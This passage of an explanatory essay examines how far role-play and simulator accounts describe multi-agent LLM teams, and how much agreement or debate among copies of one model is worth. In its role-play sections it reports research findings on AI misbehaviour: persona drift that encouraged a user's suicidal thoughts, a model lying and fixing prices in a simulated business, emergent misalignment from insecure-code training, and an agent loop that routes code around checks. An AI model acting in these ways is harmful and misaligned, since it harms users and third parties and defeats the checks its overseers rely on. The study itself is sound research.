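The simulator description comes from janus, a pseudonymous writer whose 2022 essay *Simulators* influenced Shanahan and colleagues. The essay compares a trained model to the laws of physics, and the characters to things that move according to those laws. The same model will continue a story for either the hero or the villain. A foolish answer from a model may therefore show only how one character did in one situation, just as a student failing a chemistry exam doesn't show that the laws of physics are bad at chemistry.

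On this view, we can say that a character wants something, plans for it and gets it, but not that the model wants what the character wants. Nor can we say that the model wants to play its characters well, because that would assume another agent playing them.

Shanahan and colleagues likewise deny that the simulator has beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". They write that a chatbot acts but does not act for itself. In their view, a user who tricks it into making threats shows that the model can produce a nasty character, not that an entity with its own agenda was hiding behind the polite one. They allow that a character can appear to have beliefs and goals to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. They take no position on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to separate characters.

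These claims were about base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues said it was unclear how well the account would apply to models with further training, and that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down.

### How later training steadies the character

Developers now work hard to train a model to answer as one character, usually a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected up to 1,200 answers per role. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that fitted each role, and looked for the main ways these averages differed between roles.

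The roles differed most along a dimension that ran from roles like "reviewer" and "consultant" to roles like "bard" and "ghost". On a scale where the most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the models' ordinary assistant was 0.03 from the "reviewer" and "consultant" end, whereas it was somewhere in the middle on the other nine dimensions that Lu and colleagues checked. When they artificially pushed the models' internal activity away from the assistant's end, the models became more likely to say that they were somebody else. A very similar set of dimensions turned up in the base version of Gemma, so the later training seems to have selected a region that was already there.

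The models do not always stay in that region. They stayed close to the assistant during coding and other bounded tasks, but drifted away in emotional conversations and when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues could prevent this by limiting how far the activity moved. They conclude that training only loosely ties a model to its character. Anthropic's *persona vectors* mentions a more public lapse, when xAI's chatbot Grok for a brief period sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". The three models Lu and colleagues studied are small by current standards, and the larger models in today's agent teams may drift less.

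Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training mostly refines this one character, which they call the Assistant. Their account explains some puzzling results. Training a model to slip security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. This does not happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious character would sabotage code unasked, while writing insecure code on request is merely obedient.

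They also report an observation that fits the simulator description well. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model continued the request as though it were a line in a data file for a programming notebook, and wrote no poem. A heavily trained model can still behave much like a base model outside the Assistant's usual setting.

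So the original accounts need amending, because a current model usually plays roughly the same character, whereas a 2022 base model might have played almost any. We can now predict a lot from what that character is like.

### Shevlin's three frameworks

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares three positions on whether language models have mental states. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher, sets aside consciousness and considers only the mental states people use to explain behavior in everyday life, mainly beliefs, desires and intentions.

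People who see language models as "mindless machines" think that crediting them with mental states such as beliefs is false and inappropriate. They often argue that next-word prediction already explains everything the models do. Shevlin replies that most complex systems have correct explanations at several levels. We can describe a person's nerve cells firing without showing that the person has no beliefs, and the same is true of describing a model's matrix multiplications.

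"Mere roleplayers" agree that the models have no beliefs, but think it is useful to talk as if the models' characters had them. Shevlin based this position on a more cautious one in Shanahan and colleagues' paper, and he has two objections to the stronger version.

Shevlin's first objection is that users can't keep thinking of the chatbot as playing a role. People watching a play can easily remember that nobody is really dying. But a companion app such as Replika talks in the first person, uses emotional language and builds a relationship with the user, which wears down the user's sense that it is a performance. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

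This is a good objection to advising the public to think of models as playing roles. It tells us much less about whether that description is true, since people can also find a correct description hard to keep in mind. It is also unclear how far the objection applies to an engineer reading the logs of a team of coding agents, which nobody designed to win her affection. Shevlin's own alternative, that models have thin and partial beliefs, seems at least as hard to keep in mind after a long conversation with Replika.

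The second, more serious objection is that every familiar case of role-play requires a player with a mind. An actor's character sounds angry because a real person intends to sound angry, and novels make sense because novelists work out what their characters would do. Shevlin asks why treating a language model's character as having beliefs and intentions predicts its behavior so well if the model itself has none at all.

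A defender can answer that the training text came from people with minds, and that the model recombines their patterns. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can make sense even though no one intended it. He thinks this explains base models, which switch between voices, better than it explains current agents, which keep a consistent character while they search the web, take in new information and cooperate with other agents.

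I think a better reply is to deny the presupposition, as the simulator description does. A weather simulation can produce a storm without any part of the computer intending one. Marks and colleagues describe a similar "operating system" view, on which later training changes the character in the simulation without adding a new agent outside it. The consistency that impresses Shevlin would then belong to the character.

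Even if this reply is right, something in the system has to register what a search of the codebase found, combine it with the task and affect the next command, or the character won't stay consistent. Shevlin would call that a minimal belief. Someone who prefers the simulator description would call it part of the model's representation of what the character believes. Both would predict the same next command, so the choice between the two descriptions hardly matters to an engineer who wants to know what the coder will do.

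It would matter if the character's preferences differed from those of the system around it. Marks and colleagues discuss one possible sign of this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a human user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will ask for a simple probability calculation, and if it lands tails, for help with poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, while over many variants of the test the base version typically stayed near 50-50. The user in the passage has no reason to get heads more often than tails, and the Assistant isn't the one talking. Perhaps the Assistant's preferences influence what other characters say, or perhaps training has given the model a preference of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle the matter.

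### Minimal cognitive agents

Shevlin's third position is that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He distinguishes deep mental concepts from shallow ones. Nausea is a deep concept because the word refers partly to how a particular kind of body produces the state. We ascribe beliefs mostly from stable patterns in behaviour, which makes belief a shallower concept. If a friend avoids meat year after year, we say she believes eating it is wrong, without examining her brain.

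He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs vary in these ways. People hold religious convictions very differently from beliefs about where they left their glasses. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they often fail to draw the obvious consequences. A chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to chess, while a language model's cover almost anything people write about.

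One worry is that this makes it too easy to count a system as having beliefs. Philosophers who think that beliefs are specific structures in the mind, as Jerry Fodor did, will reply that we can predict a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it even if it has none. Shevlin accepts that models may not have beliefs in Fodor's sense, and suggests looking for a broader category that covers both humans and models. Whether a useful category of that kind exists is an open question.

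His dimensions are still useful for describing teams. The planner can freely combine its information about the old reset links with everything else in its context. That information never reached the coder or the reviewer, so the team as a whole can't combine it with anything. On that dimension, "the team believes the links must keep working" scores close to zero, even if the same claim about the planner scores rather well.

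### Played goals can do real harm

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is not necessarily safe just because it is only playing a character who wants to survive. They point out that an agent able to send email or use a bank account can do real damage while playing a character, and that a user whose money it steals will not care that it was role-playing.

The software that carries out an agent's commands checks whether each one is valid and perhaps whether the agent has permission, but it cannot check whether the agent is sincere or playing a role. If the reviewer agent starts playing a tired employee who approves changes without reading them, it outputs "approve", and the script merges the code just as it would for a diligent reviewer. Marks and colleagues mention a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.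 Real suppliers would have lost money whether the lies were attributed to the model or to a character it was playing.

Role-play is more complicated in teams, because one agent may take as a premise something another wrote in character. Suppose an agent playing a confident manager writes in a shared file that the security department has already cleared a change. The next agent to read the file sees no sign that the claim was improvised, and may reasonably treat it as information.

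The role-play description still helps the engineer decide what to fix, because it leads her to ask where a goal came from. If a prompt or a strange conversation brought out the bad character, removing that text may be enough, but a trait that training has built into the Assistant will return in every new instance. She should base the decision to cut off an agent's access to the company's bank account on what the agent is likely to do, wherever its goal came from.

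### Who plays the parts in a team

Whether role-play describes a team well depends on how the team runs, and three arrangements can produce transcripts that look almost the same.

In the simplest case, one instance writes every part. An engineer asks a model to write a discussion between a planner, a coder and a reviewer, and acts on the conclusion. Models are good at keeping track of characters with different information and opposing aims. Marks and colleagues quote a short story by a base model in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself, and David writes a lukewarm one. But all of the information was in one context, and Linda stayed ignorant only as long as the model kept writing her that way. Similarly, if the same instance writes the coder's reasoning and then the reviewer's verdict, any agreement between them is like agreement between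 two characters in a novel, and the reviewer has no information that the coder lacked.

The password-reset team uses separate instances of one model. The reviewer really doesn't know the engineer's instructions, because nothing has put them into its context. It is less clear that the team has three characters. Lu and colleagues found that models prompted to be a debugger or a lawyer typically took on the job but still described themselves as an AI. So the planner, coder and reviewer may all be the same Assistant with different instructions and reading material. They don't share memories, though, as they would if they were one actor playing three parts.

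We can extend the game of twenty questions to this case by asking each instance what the team plans to do about the old links. If no shared file mentions them, each instance will generate an answer that fits its own context, and these answers may differ between instances and between attempts. If the task list contains a line about the links, the answers should mostly converge. It makes sense to say the team has settled on a plan once the plan is written somewhere that all the members read.

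When the agents run on different models, no single simulator plays all the parts, so the group isn't just one model talking to itself. The models may also have different default characters. Lu and colleagues found that the traits closest to each model's ordinary assistant included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, "educational" and "meticulous" for Qwen, and "diplomatic" and "supportive" for Llama. The same reviewer's prompt could therefore produce a stricter reviewer on one model than on another. But roles fell in a very similar order along the main dimension in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. Different companies' models seem to have learned much the same characters, presumably because their training text was similar.

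### Too many minds

The simulator description can easily lead people to credit a model with more, although they often adopt it to credit the model with less. Shanahan and colleagues write of an "infinity" of simulacra and of a multiverse of possible stories. Someone who takes this literally replaces one doubtful mind with an enormous number of them. In a team, that number grows with every instance and every regenerated reply. Marks and colleagues consider further candidates, including an "actor" character who plays the Assistant and an implied author who plans the story.

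The superposition describes what the system could produce next and how likely each possibility is. In a game of twenty questions, the yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2<sup>20</sup> objects, or a little over a million. Before the first question, the chatbot might go on to name any of a huge number of objects, but nobody would say that it is having a million thoughts. Similarly, a reviewer that would approve in seven out of ten attempts and object in the other three is one instance with a 70 per cent chance of approving, not ten reviewers or even two. Telling the manager that probability is more useful than saying the instance contains several reviewers.

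Characters can also have their own ideas of what they are. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a chatbot playing a character afraid of death would try to protect, and find several candidates: the hardware, the process that serves all its users, the one instance in the conversation, or a saved copy to restart later. A character could also identify with a group. In Qwen and Llama, the second most important difference between roles ran roughly from collective characters, such as "swarm" and "hive", to individual ones, such as "teenager". A model can therefore play a swarm in a single context with no other agents around. When agents call themselves a swarm, we need other evidence that they are acting like one.

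### Goals that no character voices

Both accounts are harder to apply in the opposite case, where a system reliably brings about a result that none of its characters mentions, plans or wants. The role-play description assigns goals to characters, so in its simple version there is no goal to describe.

Marks and colleagues extend the idea of a model simulating characters in two useful ways. In what they call the router view, a company trains an assistant to keep users engaged, and the model learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character may sincerely want to help, joke or argue, and none wants engagement, but the model switches between them in order to keep users engaged. Marks and colleagues also imagine a model that writes the Assistant into a story with a bad ending, like a television series about a decent man's corruption. The plot leads toward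 the Assistant becoming corrupt, even though the Assistant has no plan to do so.

Both of these happen inside one model, and the second needs a context in which the plot can develop. If one instance voices the whole team, we can look for such a plot in its text. With separate instances, the selection may happen outside every model. In the month when the password-reset team's code kept getting merged by some route that avoided the checks, the coder would try one version, a check would block it, and the coder would try another. The script merged whichever version got through. Over many rounds, this loop searches for routes around the checks much as the router searches for an engaging character, though the coder only "wants" to finish its task and the script is a few lines of ordinary code.

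If a team's code is avoiding checks but none of the characters its agents play wanted to avoid them, an engineer could try describing the entire loop as a simulator and the team as a character inside it. This character has no lines of its own, so she can't look for a goal in what it says. She would have to block the route the code is using to get past the checks and see whether the team's code starts getting past them another way.

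## What "consensus" and "debate" mean when the members are copies of one model

Suppose that after the trouble with the old links, the engineer adds two more reviewers to the password-reset team. All three reviewers run on the same model and read the same task list, and the script now merges a change only if at least two of them write "approve". All three approve the next change, and the planner reports that the reviewers have reached a consensus. The engineer's manager will probably find this more reassuring than a single approval. Whether it should reassure him more depends mostly on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes, which the engineer can measure.

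### One word, several procedures

Engineers use "vote", "debate" and "consensus" for procedures that differ a lot in what the agents see and in how much evidence their agreement provides.

Instances can vote without giving reasons or seeing each other's answers. But the word "vote" suggests that each instance considered the question separately, and a vote is better evidence than a single answer only to the extent that they did.

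In most research on "multi-agent debate", agents repeatedly revise their answers. Each agent answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a few rounds, software counts the final answers. No agent has to take a side, and all of them may have agreed from the start.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes competitive debate, in which two agents defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. This is closer to a debate in a parliament. The transcript will contain plenty of reasons, but the agents give them to defend the answers they were assigned. If the engineer assigns an agent to argue for merging the code, the agent will find something to say for merging, whatever the code is like.

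When people deliberate, as on a jury, we expect them to pool what they know and change their minds when somebody gives a good reason. A jury's agreement impresses us because twelve people with different lives could have disagreed and had the chance to say so.

In distributed computing, "consensus" has a much narrower technical meaning. Machines that hold copies of a bank's records may have to agree on which of two payments came first, even if some of the machines crash. A consensus protocol has to ensure that all the working machines eventually settle on the same value, and that one of the machines proposed it. The protocol does not have to ensure that the value is true, so machines that all receive the same wrong amount can still reach consensus on it. The three reviewers' approvals come close to consensus in this sense, but the manager is likely to think of the jury.

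### What three votes are worth

Suppose three voters each answer yes-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so one voter being wrong about a question doesn't change the chance that the others are wrong. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. As more such voters join, that figure rises towards 100 per cent, a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

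A unanimous verdict is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely before the vote, a unanimous verdict is right with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 per cent, where 0.343 is the chance that all three voters are right and 0.027 (0.3³) is the chance that all three are wrong. A two-to-one verdict is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two.

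Now suppose that the three always err together. Every verdict is then unanimous, so majority and unanimous verdicts are both right 70 per cent of the time, and unanimity gives us no extra reason to trust a verdict.

Real agents fall in between. Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions, chosen at random, all three voters give one voter's answer, and on the rest they answer independently. The correlation between any two voters' errors is then 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The majority is right 73.4 per cent of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right about 74.5 per cent of the time. Compared with independent voters, majority accuracy is 5 points lower and unanimous accuracy is 18 points lower. Shared errors therefore matter more to someone who relies on unanimous approval as a sign of safety than to someone who just wants a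 slightly better answer.

Statisticians often summarise this loss as an effective number of voters. If n voters' errors all have variance v, and every pair has correlation r, then their average error has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average error of m independent voters has variance v/m. Setting these equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten agents with r = 0.6 count for about 1.6 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4). A hundred would count for about 1.66, and no number would count for more than 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

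Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that this number measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right. It also does not mean that one or two agents could replace the ten. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the comparison of raw average errors is exact only if the voters' errors have equal variances, which for right-or-wrong answers usually means that the voters are equally accurate.

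### How often different models err together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators gave. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were correct 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for nine independent voters of the same accuracy. The panel as a whole scored 72.0 per cent, and its best member alone scored 71.8 per cent.

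People often disagree about questions of this kind, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation for human annotators gave 5.79 effective voters.

More capable models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was still right 93.3 per cent of the time, a little above their average individual accuracy.

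Both of these panels mixed models from several companies. Copies of a single model are likely to share more errors, and there is some evidence that they do. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. On one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, however, judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than judges from different families. Even exact copies don't always make the same errors, because software picks each token partly at random and two runs can differ. The engineer can't work out r from the model's name, so she would have to give her reviewers a batch of old changes with known faults and count how often they miss the same ones.

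### Agents that agree without talking

Copies can also agree on things that have no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an early version of an experiment in which 30 agents on the same model started at the same moment and had to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs submitted a first story titled "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

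If 18 of 30 human colleagues picked the same unusual name, we would guess that they had discussed it. These agents shared weights and a similar prompt, which seems to have been enough to produce the same choice. Anthropic calls this a failure from conformity, but the word may mislead, since people usually conform to something they have seen others do. A name isn't right or wrong, so the episode shows a lack of variety but doesn't measure correlated errors. It does give some reason to expect them, since agents that choose the same name will probably also overlook the same line of code. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be the same model.

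Copies of one model can agree because they started out alike or because they have read each other's answers. When an engineer lets reviewer agents "debate", their agreement can come from both causes.

### Why debate can leave the average belief unchanged

In the model of repeated revision that Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use in *Debate or Vote*, an agent's "belief" in an answer is just the probability that it will give that answer next. They proved that under certain conditions, the belief in the correct answer is expected to stay the same from one round to the next.

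We can picture each agent as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round of debate, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer it reads, including its own. If there are five agents, and each urn starts with 7 balls for the correct answer and 3 for a wrong one, an average of 3.5 answers will be correct in the first round. Each urn will then hold an average of 10.5 correct balls out of 15, which is still 70 per cent.

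The proportion will move in any particular debate. If all five agents happen to answer correctly, it rises to 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent. If only two do, it falls to 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent. On average, the rises and falls cancel exactly, which makes this a process called a martingale.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that each agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds at the start for identical agents that all read each other. The second, built into the urn, is that agents learn only by counting, so a careful proof and a bare assertion each add one ball. The reasons given for an answer, which make a human debate worth having, therefore have no effect in the model.

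The theorem therefore allows debate to improve the agents' average belief, but only if correct answers have more influence than wrong ones or the other assumption fails. For example, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the expected belief rises if agents state how confident they are and their confidence tends to be higher when they are correct. A theorem by Hu and others, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites alongside Choi's, gives conditions under which the debated answer is correct more often than a vote. The theorems don't contradict each other because they start from different assumptions.

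The theorem is about each agent's expected belief, not the group's answer. Five independent agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time reach 83.7 per cent by voting. If they then debate until they are always unanimous, the group will be right only as often as any one member, which is still 70 per cent of the time. Debate can therefore make the group less accurate without making any agent less accurate on average, because it removes the independence that made voting useful.

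### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, voting 76.9 per cent, and the best of nine debate arrangements 73.8 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9. Debate fell furthest behind voting in arithmetic, where Qwen agents scored 99 per cent by voting and 67 per cent after reading each other's work for five rounds. Debate did slightly better than voting on some sets, such as common-sense questions for Qwen.

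They also tried locking in an agent's answer whenever it was correct, so that the agent could persuade others but could not be persuaded to change its answer. In one debate arrangement, accuracy on formal logic rose from 50 to 68 per cent. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, but the result fits the theorem's account of where gains must come from.

Newer models don't always behave like the urns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found no upward drift with the older Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain over voting with Qwen3-4B. With similar amounts of computation, debate among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 per cent on eight sets of questions, against 71.6 per cent for a vote among 20 answers. This is evidence that the theorem doesn't describe every model, but more than three quarters of the gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, where the score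 rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also give a useful way to measure whether debate improves on a vote. Suppose a vote is right on 74 questions out of 100. On another 10, a minority of agents has the correct answer, and on the last 16, no agent does. If debate rescues 4 of the minority's 10 correct answers and finds a new correct answer to 1 of the 16, but leads the group to abandon 3 of the 74, the net gain is 2. Debate helps only if the group rescues and discovers more correct answers than it abandons, and it can rescue only answers that at least one agent has already proposed.

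*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examines how debate affects both agreement and accuracy. Three copies of one model debated questions from a set of 2,400. For comparison, the same three agents reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. This separates the effect of communication from the effect of extra time to think.

| After three rounds | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
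|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 (could be chance) | +1.2 |
| Questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 | +3.6 |

In longer debates, Batra and colleagues followed groups of three agents that disagreed at the start. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 per cent of these groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent of groups whose members reconsidered without communicating. The three debaters were then equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three agents that never communicated were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. These figures imply a correlation of at least 0.90 between the debaters' successes and failures, compared with 0.38 or less without communication.

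The same debate can therefore produce a slightly better answer and make the agents' agreement much less informative. The engineer may be happy with that if she only wants the answer, but if she treats unanimity as a reason to skip her own check, she should prefer the three answers the agents gave before they read each other's.

### Whether the agents changed their minds for reasons

The transcript of such a debate usually looks like deliberation. An agent writes that another agent has pointed out an error, works through the problem again and gives a new answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether this reasoning produces the new answer by making agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 65.4 per cent of the cases where a Qwen agent changed its answer during debate, the forced answer already matched the new one, compared with 22.3 per cent when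 agents reconsidered alone. Agents in debate apparently often switched answers before writing the reasoning for the switch.

The agents do seem to respond to the arguments they read, though persuasive arguments need not be correct. When the researchers showed Qwen agents only the others' reasoning, without their final answers, the agents moved about twice as far as when they saw only the answers. The explanation an agent writes afterwards is poor evidence of why it changed. All three models were small, with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

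Adding a judge does not guarantee better reasons. Chen and colleagues had pairs of different models look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses and scored the results from 0 to 100, giving extra weight to finding every mistake. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone. When it argued against DeepSeek-R1, with another GPT-4o-mini as judge, the score fell to 24.9. Debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and the judge often believed them. When the same two models tried to reach agreement instead, they scored 79.2, but they tended to repeat each other and drop disagreements that mattered.

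Chen and colleagues explain the poor result with game theory. A debater that gains only by winning has no built-in reason to tell the truth, so there is always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer. A perfectly rational judge would ignore them and do no worse than before, but real judges can do worse. Chen and colleagues accept that other researchers have found settings in which debate before a judge helps, and they cite evidence that models argue more persuasively for correct answers, an asymmetry that the urns lack.

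### Facts that only one member has

So far the agents have all read the same material. Human meetings are useful in large part because people know different things, and agents with different information could benefit from talking in the same way. The password-reset planner had the information that the old links had to keep working, and it could have saved the project by telling the other agents in a single sentence.

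Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with 65 puzzles of a kind psychologists call hidden profiles. In one, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. The facts all four share make a hill look like a poor choice. One agent alone knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, and the other two hold facts that count against the tunnel. The group can see that it should choose the hill only by combining these facts. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

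Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The agents could combine facts once someone had mentioned them, but they rarely asked what the others knew, and settled on the answer suggested by the facts they already shared. Li and colleagues kept most of the puzzles only after checking that agents with partial information did badly on them, so the scores don't show how often groups fail this way in ordinary work.

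People find these puzzles hard too, so the picture of a jury that gives "consensus" its good reputation is partly idealised. On three of the puzzles, human groups' accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, while people given all the facts reached 60.4 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when given all the facts. A review of many such experiments, which *Consilience* (2026) cites, found that human groups spend much more time on facts everybody already has than on facts only one person has.

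Anthropic ran a similar test in 2026 with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models scored between 17 and 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from chance, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100. The facts shared by all members favoured the wrong option, and discussion mostly failed to correct for this. Mythos 5's result shows that groups of copies can avoid this failure, since all four members ran on the same model and still used facts that only one of them knew.

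No simple setting would fix the rest. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will do better when the dissenter has a decisive fact and worse when the dissenter is mistaken or lying. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that some models were too willing to believe an unreliable source.

### Four ways to make agreement worth more

Models may debate badly because developers have mostly trained them to work alone. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model solve maths problems several times, read two of its own solutions and answer again, and they rewarded it for correct answers. After ordinary training, debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B was on average 0.6 points less accurate than a vote, but after the new training it was 4.9 points more accurate.

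Liu and colleagues extend Choi's theorem to explain this. They add a "private critique", the weight an agent gives each answer after examining the arguments, and prove that the expected belief in the correct answer rises if the critique gives that answer more weight than the agent already did. The guaranteed rise shrinks with each round, while the agents become more alike. This is the strongest evidence that copies of one model can have real debates, but it comes from mathematics, where correct answers are easy to reward. It is less clear how to reward a good review of password-reset code.

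Another option is to mix models. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to supply missing evidence and concede good points instead of trying to win, the pair averaged 83.5 over ten runs, against 81.0 for the better model alone. The gain was smaller or absent when one model was much weaker. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in voting, where including weaker models can make the members' errors more independent but also more frequent. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, compared with 1.41 for GPT, Claude and Grok, but on one of two datasets its majority was right slightly less often (91.5 per cent against 93.3).

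The engineer could also give her reviewers different evidence. One could read the task list, another the original conversation with the planner, and a third could click on an old reset link and report what happened. They would still share one model, but a gap in the task list would no longer mislead all three. A fixed procedure for sharing their findings may help if they need to combine them. Li and colleagues report that a simple structured protocol substantially improved their groups' results. For a team of copies, using different evidence seems the most promising of the four options, because it removes a known cause of shared errors and she can confirm this by reading the prompts.

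Finally, software could sometimes choose the minority's answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The models ended in a two-to-one split on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 25.5 per cent of those. He, Qiao and colleagues see this as the majority suppressing correct answers. But on yes-no questions, independent voters who were each right about three quarters of the time would produce much the same figure, so the figure alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with the vote.

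He and colleagues tested whether features of a debate can predict when the minority is right. They trained a small statistical program on features such as whether the minority introduced new arguments and how many endorsements each side received. The program overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 right ones, a net gain of 1.71 percentage points over all the questions. GPT-4o, judging the same debates, overturned 70 wrong majorities but also 94 right ones, a net loss of 1.37 points. The program's gain is small and probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned its threshold separately for each set of questions.

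### What would earn each word

To justify saying "the reviewers voted", we need only a log that shows each answer and the rule for counting them. We can say "they reached consensus", in the distributed-computing sense, after checking only that they all ended with the same value.

If the engineer wants to present the reviewers' agreement as independent support, she should save each reviewer's answer before it reads the others', then test the reviewers on old changes with known faults. She can count how often a unanimous approval was right instead of calculating the effective number of voters. Her manager would learn far more from "Three copies of one model approved it, and such approvals have been right 75 per cent of the time" than from "the reviewers agree".

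"They debated it" suggests that the exchange helped. She could compare the debated answers with a vote among fresh instances that used the same amount of computation, and count the correct answers the debate gained and lost. If she uses a judge, she should also check that it does better with the debaters' arguments than with the code alone. If these tests show no gain, she can write "they revised their answers after reading each other's", which is accurate and doesn't imply that the exchange helped.

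Saying "they deliberated" or "they considered the old links" requires more evidence, because it implies that a reason held by one member could have changed the outcome. She can test this by giving the rule about old links to only one reviewer, letting all three discuss code that breaks the links, and repeating the test twenty times. She should then run it again with an irrelevant rule of the same length. If the group usually rejects the code in the first case and usually approves it in the second, she can fairly say that the reviewers considered the links.

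## Job titles for AI agents and what they show about a team's competence

The engineer calls the third agent in her password-reset team "the reviewer" because she typed that word near the top of its prompt. The title doesn't give the agent experience, skill or a reason to care about missing mistakes. But when her manager, who has never seen the prompt, hears that a reviewer approved the change, he may picture someone with years of experience who got the job by being good at finding mistakes and would be embarrassed to miss a big one.

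Some engineers do make other substantial changes to an agent when they give it a job title, though, and some teams with job titles do excellent work. We need to know what else the engineer changed to tell how much a title shows about a team's competence.

### Software companies made of prompts

Two research systems from 2023 made job titles for AI agents popular. One of them, *MetaGPT* (Hong et al., 2023), modelled a group of agents on a software company. From a user's one-line request for a program, the product manager wrote a list of requirements, the architect turned it into a design, the project manager divided the design into tasks, the engineer wrote the code and the tester wrote tests for it. Each title came with a template for a document, and each agent worked from what the earlier ones had written.

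In *ChatDev*, Qian and colleagues (2023) had their agents talk in pairs instead. For example, a "chief executive" and a "chief technology officer" discussed the basic design, and a programmer later went over the code with a reviewer and then with a tester.

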